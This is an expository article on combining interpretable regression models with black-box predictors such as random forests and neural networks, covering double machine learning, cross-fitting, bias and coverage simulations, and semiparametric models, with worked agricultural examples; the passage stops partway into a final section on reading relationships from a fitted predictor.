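# Combining Interpretable Statistical Models with Black-Box Predictors to Learn How Variables Are Related

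## What statistical models and predictors each offer, and how they can be combined

Researchers often measure several quantities on the same people, places or objects to find out how one of them, the response Y, depends on the others, the explanatory variables X. Two kinds of fitted model relate X to Y. An interpretable statistical model, most commonly linear regression, has few parameters, each of which describes part of the relationship. A black-box predictor, such as a random forest or a neural network, is a flexible function with thousands or millions of parameters. Its users judge it by its predictions because they cannot tell from its parameters how X and Y are related.

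A regression describes clearly how variables are related, but the description may be wrong because the analyst chose the shape of the relationship in advance. A black-box predictor often predicts the responses more accurately, at least with plenty of data, but it does not provide such a description. Statisticians, economists, psychologists and physicists have therefore developed ways to combine the two.

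### A small regression

Suppose that six wheat fields received different amounts of nitrogen fertiliser and gave these harvests (the numbers are invented):

| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (tonnes per hectare) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Linear regression describes them with the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁X + ε

Here β₀ is the average yield without fertiliser, the regression coefficient β₁ is the difference in average yield between fields that differ by one unit of nitrogen, and ε is the deviation of a single field from the average. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the β₀ and β₁ that minimise the sum of the squared deviations. For the six fields it gives 3.5 tonnes without fertiliser and 0.20 tonnes more for each extra 10 kg.

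Six other fields would have given a somewhat different slope. The 95% confidence interval, here 0.10 to 0.31, expresses this uncertainty. If the equation has the right form, intervals computed this way contain the true slope in 95% of repeated samples. In a real example, *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) fits a line to Portuguese school records and finds that one more point in Portuguese was associated with 0.77 more points in mathematics, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91.

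Goodness of fit measures how closely the line follows the data it was fitted to. The usual measure, R², is the share of the variation in Y that the line reproduces. For the wheat, R² is fairly high, at 0.87, even though a straight line is the wrong form for the relationship. Yield climbs steeply and then flattens. The model is therefore misspecified, meaning that it cannot express the true relationship.

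The slope of a misspecified line can still be interpreted as a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of fields, with more weight on pairs whose fertiliser levels are far apart (*Assumption Lean Regression*, 2018). But this average depends on which X values are in the sample, as Buja, Berk and colleagues prove in *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014) for linear regression in general. Fitting the line to only the three least fertilised fields gives a slope of 0.35 tonnes per 10 kg, while fitting it to the three most fertilised gives 0.03. Two research teams could publish these slopes, both outside the interval above, without either making an error about its own fields.

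Researchers can also mistake an assumption of the equation for a finding. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (Carlin and Moreno-Betancur, 2023) revisits a study of 180 young children that Carlin had worked on. The regression estimated that infected kidneys were 4.1 mm longer than healthy ones. Because the two fitted curves were parallel, the caption to the main figure described the enlargement as similar at all ages. A first look at the data had suggested a roughly constant gap, but the curves were parallel because the equation had no term that would have let the gap change with age.

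The obvious way to improve the wheat model is to use a more flexible equation. A squared term lets the line bend, and with enough further terms the curve passes through every point. Goodness of fit never gets worse as terms are added, so it can't show when to stop. Researchers can instead use test error, the average prediction error on data not used to fit the model. When data are scarce, they estimate it by cross-validation. They split the data into K parts, fit the model on all but one, measure its error on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been left out once. With six fields, each field can be its own part.

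| Equation | Typical error on the fitted fields | Typical error on the left-out field |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.40 tonnes | 0.71 tonnes |
| Line with a squared term | 0.07 tonnes | 0.13 tonnes |
| Polynomial through every fitted point | 0 tonnes | 1.54 tonnes |

The polynomial fits its data perfectly but has the worst test error (errors are root mean squares). When fitted without the most fertilised field, it predicts 3.5 tonnes for that field, while the actual figure is 6.1. This is overfitting, where the curve follows accidents of the data it was fitted to and so does badly on new data.

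### How a random forest and a neural network predict

A random forest consists of decision trees. A tree splits the data by simple rules and predicts the average response of each resulting group. For the wheat, the best single rule separates fields with less than 45 kg of nitrogen from the rest and predicts 3.65 tonnes for the first group and about 5.8 for the second. Real trees keep splitting, on many variables. The forest grows many trees, each on a random resample of the data, and averages their predictions. Liang (2025) adds in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that the algorithm commonly searches only a random subset of the variables for each split, which makes the trees less alike. Averaging smooths out the steps in the predictions, but the forest contains no number that corresponds to "tonnes per extra 10 kg", only many thresholds, each of which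 applies within one branch of one tree.

A neural network passes the explanatory variables through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. With one explanatory variable and one intermediate layer, the prediction is

f(x) = v₁·g(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·g(w₂x + b₂) + …

where g is often the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Training adjusts the weights v, w and b step by step to reduce the prediction error. With enough units, even this one-layer network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded range.

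The weights cannot be interpreted as regression coefficients, even though they look like them, because different weights can produce the same predictions. Doubling w₁ and b₁ while halving v₁ leaves the prediction unchanged for every x, as does swapping the first unit with the second. A weight of 0.8 and a weight of 1.6 may therefore belong to the same fitted relationship. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many such transformations, for transformers (the architecture behind language models) as well as small networks. The activity inside the network can also vary: *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that networks with exactly the same input-output function can have nearly uncorrelated internal representations. The function as a whole stays the same, and Freiesleben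 and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to learn about the world from a network should study that function rather than individual weights.

The school example also shows the appeal of networks. A three-layer network reduced the mean squared test error for mathematics grades to 8.9, from 16.0 for the line. Part of this gain must come from the extra variables, because the line used only the Portuguese grade while the network used every recorded attribute of the pupils.

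### Modelling to explain and modelling to predict

The choice between the two kinds of model depends on the purpose. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, from predictive modelling, which uses a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. Explanatory modellers treat the function relating inputs to the outcome as causal, build it from theory, use it to test existing hypotheses, and try above all to avoid systematic error. Predictive modellers need only associations, build the function from the data, apply it to new cases, and accept some systematic error if total error falls.

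These differences affect which variables to include. In a regression study of 461 eBay coin auctions, the economists left out the number of bidders because bidders' own choices determine it and including it would have obscured the effects of the seller's decisions. Someone forecasting the final price halfway through an auction has good reason to include the number of bidders so far. Conversely, one leading team in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, found that information about actors and directors did not improve its accuracy, although a study meant to explain taste in films would almost certainly need it.

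Shmueli argues that researchers in many fields assume a model with high explanatory power must predict well, and never check. She and Otto Koppius reviewed 1,072 articles in two leading information-systems journals from 1990 to 2006 and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, of which seven had done the predictive modelling or testing properly. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, and every model has some degree of each. Leo Breiman had gone further in a 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics, advising analysts to get accuracy first and look for understanding afterwards.

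### Why a wrong model can predict better than the true one

It seems natural that the true equation should also predict best. With unlimited data it would. With a finite sample it may not, and a short formula shows why. Let Y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and the noise ε has variance σ². Let f̂ be the function that a researcher fits to a random sample. Averaged over samples and over noise, the squared prediction error for a new case at x is

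E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

The noise term σ² remains even if f is known exactly. The middle term is the squared bias, the squared gap between the truth and the average of the fitted functions over many samples, and it comes from misspecification. The last term is the variance, which is how much the fitted function varies from sample to sample. Cross-validation and test sets measure only the sum of the three terms.

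Shmueli works through the simplest case. Suppose the true equation is Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε, and a researcher compares it with a false one that leaves out x₂. The true equation has no bias, but it needs an estimate of β₂ from noisy data, and the error in that estimate adds variance. The false equation avoids this variance at the price of some bias. On average over the sampled values of x₁ and x₂, it predicts better when

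σ² > β₂² · S

where S is the sum of squares, over the sample, of the part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict. Say that x₂ is the magnesium in the soil, that one more unit adds 0.1 tonnes of wheat, that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes, and that magnesium varies by about one unit among fields with the same nitrogen. Then S is roughly the number of fields n, and the condition becomes 0.25 > 0.01n. With fewer than 25 fields, the equation that wrongly ignores magnesium predicts better. With 200 fields the true equation does.

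A model that wrongly leaves out an effect can predict better than one that includes it when the data are noisy, the effect is small, the variables are strongly correlated or the sample is small. Much of social and medical science meets several of these conditions at once. A lower test error is therefore weak evidence that a model has the truer structure. The ranking of two models can also reverse as the training set grows, since the more complex model eventually predicts better, as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) points out.

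A predictor with far more parameters than data points, such as a very large neural network, can still have a low test error. Textbooks often say that variance must keep growing with the number of parameters, but the bias-variance formula doesn't imply this. In the linear models that *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) analyses, variance becomes infinite when the number of parameters is one more or one fewer than the number of observations, and it can fall again well beyond that point.

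### Association, causal effect and mechanism

"How does nitrogen relate to yield?" can mean three things. An association is a pattern in the data, such as fields with more nitrogen having higher yields. A causal effect is what would change under an intervention, such as how much more wheat this field would give if the farmer spread another 10 kg of nitrogen. A mechanism is the process that produces the effect, here how the plant turns nitrogen into leaf and then into grain.

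If farmers put more fertiliser on their better soil, the association between fertiliser and yield overstates the causal effect, and a model's predictive accuracy will not reveal this, however high it is. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, give a medical example. A previous stay in hospital helps to predict which heart-failure patients will die, but that doesn't mean admitting fewer of them would save lives. They also object to calling causal inference "explanation", since a randomized trial can establish that a treatment works even when its mechanism is unknown.

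Adding more variables to the regression does not always help. Pregnant women who smoke differ from those who do not in diet, alcohol consumption and prenatal care, so a study of smoking and infant death should adjust for these. Birthweight is also associated with both smoking and infant death, so an automatic procedure would adjust for it too. But smoking itself lowers birthweight, and adjusting for it produces the paradoxical result that, among low-birthweight babies, those of smokers die less often. Telling helpful adjustments from harmful ones requires knowing what causes what. For a similar reason, Carlin and Moreno-Betancur warn against reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect, a habit epidemiologists call the "Table 2 fallacy", because no reasonable set of assumptions makes them all causal effects at the same time.

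*Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (Scholz and Bürkner, 2022) uses simulation to test whether predictive performance can help to choose among regressions when the aim is to estimate a causal effect. Scholz and Bürkner generated 28,800 data sets from a known causal diagram, in which a treatment affects a response and four other variables play different roles, and fitted 1,728,000 regressions to them. Some regressions adjusted for the right variables. Others left out a common cause of treatment and response, or included a variable that both of them influence. On the wheat farm, profit would be such a variable because it depends on both the fertiliser bill and the harvest. Including it improves predictions of yield but biases the nitrogen coefficient. Better prediction reliably indicated a more accurate effect estimate only among models that agreed sufficiently with the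 true causal structure. The study covers only one diagram and one family of regression models, but prediction can mislead for the same reason in other settings.

### Ways of combining the two

The combinations below can relax some of the simple model's assumptions or extract an interpretable description from the flexible model. Interpreting an association as a causal effect still requires an experiment or causal assumptions from outside the data.

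- The predictor adjusts for other variables inside one equation. The researcher keeps a single interpretable coefficient, say that of nitrogen, and leaves soil and weather to a random forest; double machine learning is a widely used way of estimating such a coefficient.
- The researcher summarizes the fitted predictor, for instance as a curve of average predicted yield against nitrogen. Freiesleben and colleagues use the name property descriptor for a summary that estimates a stated property of the data distribution as well as describing the predictor.
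- A simple model copies the predictor or shares cases with it. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the predictor's outputs, such as one short tree that imitates a forest (physicists also use the word the other way round, as Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) do in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, for a network that imitates a slow simulation); when the two share cases, the simple model takes those it handles well and the predictor takes the rest.
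- The predictor serves as a benchmark. If a theory's test error is close to that of a good predictor with the same variables, a better formula has little left to gain, and further progress needs new measurements; Liang describes a measure called completeness, the share of the achievable reduction in prediction error that the theory attains.
- The predictor serves as a critic. Researchers collect the cases that the predictor gets right and the simple model gets wrong, look for a pattern in them, and add that pattern to the simple model as a new term.
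- The researcher builds a theory into the predictor. The theory fixes the form of the equation, and a neural network supplies only the pieces that the theory leaves open, such as the curve that relates a sum of money to its value for the person who receives it.

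## Proofs and simulations: estimating one coefficient while a predictor handles the rest

An agronomist estimating how nitrogen affects wheat yield has to adjust for soil, rainfall and the previous crop. An ordinary regression gives each of these a straight-line term. If the relationship between soil acidity and yield is curved, the straight line accounts for only part of acidity's influence, and some of the rest ends up in the nitrogen coefficient. Double machine learning avoids this by using a black-box predictor to make the adjustment.

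### The model and the procedure

Let D be the variable of interest, here nitrogen, and let X from now on stand for the other explanatory variables only. The partially linear model has two equations:

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

The coefficient θ is the difference in average yield between fields that have the same X but differ by one unit of nitrogen. The function g can take any shape. The function m gives the average amount of nitrogen on fields with a given X, which varies because farmers fertilise some soils more than others. V is a field's nitrogen minus that average. V averages zero at every value of X, and U averages zero at every combination of X and D.

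Averaging the first equation over fields with the same X gives ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X), where ℓ(X) is the average yield given X. Subtracting this from the equation removes g:

Y − ℓ(X) = θ(D − m(X)) + U

So θ is the slope in a one-variable regression of leftover yield on leftover nitrogen. The researcher doesn't have to estimate g, only ℓ and m, which are ordinary problems of predicting Y from X and D from X. Linear regression already works this way. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, if both predictions are linear fits, regressing the leftovers of Y on the leftovers of D gives exactly the same coefficient as the full regression. Peter Robinson extended the idea to unrestricted functions in 1988.

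Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, turned it into a recipe that works with forests, neural networks and most other predictors:

1. Split the data at random into K parts. Four or five parts worked better than two in their simulations and applications.
2. Set one part aside. On the other parts, fit one predictor of Y from X and another of D from X.
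3. Use the two predictors on the part set aside, and subtract their predictions from the actual Y and D there. This gives each case two residuals, Ỹ and D̃.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, a rotation known as cross-fitting.
5. Regress Ỹ on D̃ over all cases.

The last step has a simple formula, and so does its standard error:

θ̂ = Σ D̃Ỹ / Σ D̃²

standard error = √(Σ D̃²û²) / Σ D̃², with û = Ỹ − θ̂D̃

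The 95% confidence interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In small samples the estimate depends somewhat on the random split, so Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with new splits and reporting the median. The controls, X, can include data that don't come as ordinary table columns, such as text. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) revisits an application that estimates how the pay for an online task affects the time it takes to fill, with the text of the task description as part of X.

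### A worked example

Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let V be +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of X. Let D = X² + V and Y = 2D + 3X², so the true θ is 2 and Y has no noise. Every figure below is what the method would give with unlimited data.

Linear regression of Y on D and X gives about 2.55. X and X² are uncorrelated here, because X² is the same at −1 as at 1, so the linear term in X removes nothing. D does correlate with X², and its coefficient absorbs part of the 3X²:

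2 + 3 · Cov(X², D) / Var(D) = 2 + 3 · (2/9) / (11/9) ≈ 2.55

Perfect predictors would give m(X) = X² and ℓ(X) = 5X². The residuals are then V and 2V, and the slope is exactly 2. Adding X² to the linear regression would give the same answer, so the predictors only help when the analyst doesn't know which terms to add.

Real predictors are imperfect. Suppose that both get the overall averages right but miss a share δ of each conditional mean's variation around its average. The residuals become V + δ(X² − 2/3) for D and 2V + 5δ(X² − 2/3) for Y, and the slope is

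(2 + 5δ² · 2/9) / (1 + δ² · 2/9)

If the predictors miss half of the variation, this is about 2.16. If they miss a quarter, it is about 2.04.

The shortcut most people would try first uses one predictor, for g, subtracts its output from Y, and regresses the remainder on D itself. If that predictor misses a share δ of the variation in 3X², the slope is 2 + (6/11)δ.

| Share of the variation missed | Shortcut: predict g only | Residuals of Y on residuals of D |
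|---|---|---|
| All | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Half | 2.27 | 2.16 |
| A quarter | 2.14 | 2.04 |
| A tenth | 2.05 | 2.01 |
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Halving the prediction errors halves the bias of the shortcut but cuts the bias of the residual method to about a quarter. In the shortcut, the part of Y that the predictor misses still varies with X. Because D also varies with X, the coefficient on D picks up some of that missed part, much as if the researcher had left out a relevant variable. In the residual method, an error in predicting Y biases the estimate only where there is also an error in predicting D. Econometricians call this property Neyman orthogonality, which means that small errors in the predictors have no first-order effect on the estimate.

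The errors in the example are systematic, and so are those of real predictors. Nearly all of them use regularisation, which pulls their predictions towards something simpler than the data suggest. This adds some bias but reduces variance, which usually improves prediction but can make the estimate of θ worse. DiTraglia and Liu (2024), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, derive the size of the bias for linear models with p control variables and n observations, where the naive method shrinks the coefficients on the controls but not the one on D. The naive method's bias is of order p/n, while the residual method's is of order p²/n². With 100 controls and 10,000 observations, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, and the ordinary sampling error, of order 1/√n, is also 0.01. The naive bias is therefore about as large as the sampling error, but the confidence interval accounts only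 for the sampling error.

They also give a Bayesian explanation. When there are many controls, shrinking their coefficients in the equation for Y independently of their coefficients in the equation for D amounts to assuming in advance that there is hardly any confounding. But confounding is the reason for including the controls.

### Why each case needs predictors fitted without it

If the researcher skips the split and fits the predictors on the same cases whose residuals go into the regression, a flexible predictor of Y will partly fit the random variation in each case's own Y. Suppose that in the example it fits a tenth of the leftover part of Y, while the predictor of D fits none of the leftover part of D. The residuals are then 1.8V for Y and V for D, so the slope is 1.8 instead of 2. If the predictors memorised both variables, the residuals would all be zero.

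Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed an example showing that this danger exists even with a good predictor. Their artificial predictor equals the true g plus a tiny fraction of each case's own deviation from it, and the fraction shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N as the number of cases N grows. The predictor is excellent by the usual standards, but when it is used on the data it was fitted to, it produces a bias that grows relative to the standard error as N increases. When it is fitted on one half of the data and used on the other, and the halves then swap roles, their simulation shows no visible bias, and the estimates are no more spread out than before. Without the swap, only half of the data would be used to estimate the coefficient.

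Ahrens and colleagues isolate the effect of the split by simulating a related model with instrumental variables, which move D but affect Y only through D. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each, with a true θ of 0 and 200 candidate instruments, only six of which carried signal. With boosted trees (sums of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before), fitting and estimating on the same data gave an average bias of 0.37, and none of the 1,000 nominal 95% intervals contained the true θ. With cross-fitting, the bias was −0.02 and 95.9% of the intervals contained the true θ. Both versions used an orthogonal formula, so the difference comes from the split.

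Splitting also lets the theory assume less about the functions. Suppose m and g are estimated with lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and that m depends on 2 variables and g on 200. Ignoring logarithms, with splitting the number of cases must be much larger than the product of these numbers (400), and without splitting it must be much larger than the sum of their squares (40,004). A sample of 10,000 easily meets the first requirement but not the second.

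### How accurate the predictors must be

Write Δm and Δℓ for the errors of the two fitted predictors at a given X. In a large sample the residual method is off by

bias = E[Δm · (Δℓ − θΔm)] / (E[V²] + E[Δm²])

Every term in the numerator contains the error in predicting D, so if that error is zero, the estimate is right no matter how bad the predictor of Y is. In the worked example, a perfect predictor of D gives exactly 2 even when the predictor of Y misses everything. A perfect predictor of Y does not guarantee the right estimate, and gives 1.89 when the predictor of D misses half.

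For the intervals to be valid, the bias must become negligible relative to the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√N. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore require that the typical error in m, multiplied by the sum of the typical errors in m and ℓ, shrink faster than 1/√N. Under this condition and mild bounds on moments, they prove that θ̂ is approximately normally distributed around θ and that the standard error given above is correct, as if the researcher had known ℓ and m.

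A common sufficient condition is that both errors shrink faster than N^(−1/4), a much weaker requirement than one would place on a parametric estimate. If both errors shrink like N^(−0.3), each is around 0.06 at 10,000 observations. That is about six times the sampling error of 0.01, but their product is 0.004.

The N^(−1/4) condition is still demanding. Ahrens and colleagues point out that no known method attains this rate when the functions depend on many variables and have no simplifying structure. The proofs for forests and neural networks assume such structure, for example smoothness or dependence on few variables, and often require particular tuning, so they may not cover software run with default settings. Researchers also can't check the condition directly. Comparing test errors shows which of two predictors is closer to the truth, but not how close either is, because test error includes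 the noise.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine whether a better procedure could work with less accurate predictors. The answer depends on what the researcher knows about the predictors. According to the summary of earlier work in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026), if the researcher knows only each predictor's total error, the standard procedure already has the best possible rate when D is a yes/no variable or V is normally distributed, but a better rate is possible for some other distributions of V.

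Their own result splits each error in two. The approximation error a is the gap between the truth and the best function that the predictor could represent. The stochastic error s comes from having to find that function with limited data. With subscripts for the function that each predictor targets, the standard guarantee for double machine learning is an error in θ of order

1/√n + (a_g + s_g)(a_m + s_m)

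In 2025 Yihong Gu had posed the question of what the best possible order is when the two predictors are of different kinds, and in 2026 he proposed an estimator with a better guarantee. Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that no method can improve on that guarantee in the worst case, except by a constant factor:

1/√n + a_g·a_m + min(a_m·s_g + s_m², a_g·s_m + s_g²)

With 10,000 observations, two predictors that can both represent the truth (a_g = a_m = 0), and stochastic errors of 0.3 for g and 0.1 for m, the standard guarantee is 0.01 + 0.03, while the best attainable order is 0.01 + 0.01. Part of the error in the standard guarantee is therefore due to the procedure rather than to the use of black boxes.

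The formula also shows that the predictor with the lowest test error need not give the best estimate of the coefficient. Suppose the predictor for g is fixed and there are two candidates for m, a simple one with a = 0.10 and s = 0.02, and a flexible one with a = 0 and s = 0.15. The simple one has the smaller total error, so a researcher who compared test errors would pick it. But it is the worse choice for estimating θ, because the terms after 1/√n come to about 0.030 with the simple candidate and 0.023 with the flexible one. These figures are orders of magnitude with the constants left out, and the theorem assumes bounded variables and enough leftover variation in D, so they don't belong in a table of results.

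### What the coefficient means

The model says that one more unit of D adds θ everywhere. If the effect is really θ(X), different for different kinds of case, the residual regression still estimates something definite:

θ = E[Var(D | X) · θ(X)] / E[Var(D | X)]

θ is an average of the effects, with each kind of case weighted by how much D varies among cases of that kind. Suppose that half of the fields are clay and half are sand. A new fertiliser adds 1 tonne on clay, where half of the fields get it, and 3 tonnes on sand, where a tenth get it. The plain average effect is 2 tonnes. The variance of D is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 on clay and 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 on sand, so θ is (0.25 · 1 + 0.09 · 3) / 0.34, or about 1.5 tonnes. That is a reasonable summary for fields like those where farmers' practice varies, but it would mislead a ministry that wanted to know what would happen if everyone adopted the fertiliser.

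Because of this averaging, *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) treats the coefficient as interpretable even when the additive form of the model is wrong. In *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data*, Habibnia, Maasoumi and Shah (2026) derive the corresponding weights for panel data (repeated observations of the same units). They find that seemingly minor choices, such as whether to analyse deviations from each unit's average or changes from one period to the next, change which effects the coefficient averages over.

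The formula fails when X determines D completely. In the worked example, set V to zero, so that D = X² and Y = 5X². Any θ then fits the data equally well with g = (5 − θ)X², including θ = 2 with g = 3X² and θ = 5 with g = 0, and collecting more data would not help. Habibnia and colleagues give a real example from bank regulation, where the size of a bank's assets in one quarter determined which rules applied to it. A predictor that uses those assets without restriction predicts the treatment perfectly, leaving no residual variation to regress on. A linear regression with assets as a control might still give an estimate, but only because it restricts the shape of g.

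Near-failures are harder to notice. If V in the worked example is ±0.1 instead of ±1, predictors that miss half of the variation give an estimate of 4.54 instead of 2.16. The numerator of the bias is the same, but the leftover variation in the denominator is a hundred times smaller. A very accurate prediction of D from X is therefore a warning sign here, though it is desirable in most uses of machine learning. The size of the residuals D̃ is easy to check before reading the coefficient.

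None of this corrects for unmeasured confounding. Suppose the example also includes a variable C, either +1 or −1, that the researcher has not recorded. It adds C to Y, and V agrees with it three times out of four. Perfect predictors of Y and D from X now give 2 + E[VC]/E[V²] = 2.5, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around 2.5. Swapping a forest for a neural network would not reveal the problem, since both adjust for the same X, and Habibnia and colleagues warn against taking agreement between predictors as evidence of a causal effect. A flexible predictor also can't fix a bad choice of controls. If X includes something that D changes, as smoking changes birthweight, the predictor will adjust for it more thoroughly.

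With panel data, researchers can remove some unmeasured influences if they make another assumption. Chen, Polselli and Clarke (2026), in *Double Machine Learning with High-dimensional Interactive Fixed Effects*, consider shocks that affect all units in the same period but to different degrees, such as a recession that hurts some firms more than others. If the shocks also affect the measured controls, the researcher can use the average of those controls across units in each period as a proxy for the shocks, and subtract their influence before the usual steps. In their simulations, this outperformed the conventional linear estimator except where the linear model was correct. The method would not remove an influence that is specific to one unit and changes over time in its own way.

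### Simulations of bias and coverage

Because the theorems describe what happens as the sample grows and the predictors improve quickly enough, simulations are useful for checking the estimates at the sample sizes researchers have. In their first simulation, Chernozhukov and colleagues used a random forest to estimate a smooth g that depends on few variables. The shortcut's estimates were substantially biased, while the double machine learning estimates were centred on the true value and followed the normal curve that the theory predicts.

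Later work is less reassuring. In *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Double Machine Learning*, Xu, Ma and Xiang (2026) simulated data from the partially linear model in six designs, each with 1,000 and with 3,000 observations. They generated 500 data sets per setting (300 for the largest design). On each data set they ran double machine learning with ten repeated splits into five parts, varying only the method that predicts Y and D. The table gives the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true θ, first for 1,000 and then for 3,000 observations. Lasso, their fifth method, performed almost the same as linear regression.

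| Design | Linear regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, θ = 0.6 | 93 → 95 | 79 → 59 | 62 → 54 | 89 → 94 |
| Nonlinear, θ = 0.6 | 3 → 0 | 96 → 98 | 94 → 81 | 96 → 89 |
| Nonlinear, θ = 5 | 3 → 0 | 87 → 75 | 17 → 0 | 19 → 9 |
| Nonlinear, yes/no D, θ = 0.6 | 87 → 71 | 97 → 93 | 95 → 96 | 99 → 94 |
| Nonlinear, yes/no D, θ = 5 | 90 → 76 | 98 → 98 | 56 → 67 | 44 → 28 |
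| 60 variables, 50 of them noise, θ = 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 92 → 19 | 0 → 0 |

As expected, the linear method does poorly in the nonlinear designs. When D is continuous, its bias there is about 0.21 at both sample sizes, or about a third of the effect when θ = 0.6. The flexible methods avoid much of this bias when θ is small, but they reach 90% coverage in only eight of their eighteen settings with 1,000 observations and in six with 3,000.

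In the linear design, more data made the forest's confidence intervals less reliable. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 observations cut the standard error from 0.036 to 0.020 but the bias only from −0.043 to −0.035, so coverage fell from 79% to 59%. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees valid intervals only if the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error. A forest with default settings did not meet that condition here, even though the true functions were straight lines.

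The bias can also depend on the size of θ, even though θ is not part of what the predictors have to adjust for. In the continuous nonlinear design, raising θ from 0.6 to 5 left the bias of linear regression unchanged, at 0.214 with 1,000 observations, but moved the neural network's bias from −0.02 to −0.36. The bias formula suggests that this happens because the bias depends on Δℓ − θΔm, the part of the error in predicting Y that is not θ times the error in predicting D. Linear regression applies the same linear operation to Y and D, so the terms in θ cancel exactly. A neural network or a set of boosted trees adapts to each target separately, so the errors no longer match, and a large θ magnifies the mismatch.

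Xu and colleagues also tried the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data and computes the interval from the spread of the results. It helped in some settings and did much worse in others. For the forest with a yes/no D, θ = 5 and 3,000 observations, the standard interval covered the true value 98% of the time and the bootstrap interval 3%, possibly because resampling duplicates cases. Copies of the same case can then appear both in the data used to fit the predictors and in the data set aside, so the two parts are no longer separate.

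The simulations use six invented designs, with tuned boosted trees and a tuned network but a forest left at its default settings. They do not test combinations of methods. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* studies this remedy, called stacking, in which the researcher predicts Y and D with a weighted mixture of several methods, including linear regression. The estimation procedure already produces cross-fitted residuals, which show how well each method predicts. Ahrens and colleagues recommend using them to choose among methods, since apparently reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. Such a comparison would probably have worked for the forest on linear data, because linear regression should predict better there. Hu and Simchi-Levi's results give reason to doubt that it always works.

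DiTraglia and Liu propose a Bayesian alternative for models with many linear controls. It models the residual variation in Y and D jointly and averages over the uncertainty in the adjustment, whereas the standard procedure treats the fitted predictors as known. They report that it has smaller errors and better coverage than the standard procedure in their simulations, and prove that the two methods have the same large-sample properties. Their main analysis assumes that the controls enter linearly, so it does not cover forests or networks.

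### An interpretable part plus an unreadable remainder

Double machine learning discards the predictors once it has θ. Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, keep the flexible part and use the whole equation to predict. They start from clinical risk scores, which add up points for a few familiar variables such as age and diabetes. Doctors can follow these scores, but the scores leave out most of what a hospital records. The model of Sani and colleagues divides the explanatory variables into a small set X₁ that people can interpret and a large set X₂ that they cannot:

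Y = h(X₁; ψ) + r(X₂γ) + ε

Here h is a simple formula, such as a weighted sum with coefficients ψ. The matrix γ condenses the many variables in X₂ into one or two combinations, and r is an unrestricted function of those combinations. A doctor can interpret ψ as in any regression and examine r separately to find patients for whom the simple score and the better prediction disagree.

The estimates have a protection similar to that of the residual method. They converge on the right values if h has the correct form and either the function r or the average of a chosen function of the variables given the condensed combinations is also correct. Representing a curved effect of age by a straight line in h will distort the estimate of ψ. The model also leaves out interactions between X₁ and X₂, so it cannot represent age mattering more for patients with an unusual laboratory result.

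Sani and colleagues tested their model in eight settings, using 50 simulated data sets of 2,000 cases in each. They compared it with linear regression and with a generalized additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per variable. In a setting where r was a sum of two squares and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the typical error on new data was 1.7 for their model, 6.1 for linear regression and 5.0 for the additive model. With a gentler r, the errors were closer, at 1.13, 1.44 and 1.39 respectively. Their model had the lowest error in seven of the eight settings.

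All the simulated data came from equations of the form the model assumes, which favours the model. The comparison also left out forests and neural networks, so it does not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by requiring a readable h. Fitting was slow, taking 50 hours on a computing cluster for 50 data sets.

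## Proofs and simulations: reading relationships from a fitted predictor

Sani and colleagues decide before fitting which part of the equation a doctor will be able to interpret. Often nobody has made that choice, and a researcher has a single forest or network that predicts well from many variables. The researcher wants to learn from it how the response varies with one variable. The weights don't contain the answer, but the researcher can feed the predictor chosen inputs and summarise its outputs. Whether the summary describes the world or only the predictor depends largely on which inputs the researcher chooses.

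### What a fitted function represents

In a traditional model every element stands for something. For the Portuguese pupils, the line that Freiesleben and colleagues fit is

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77x

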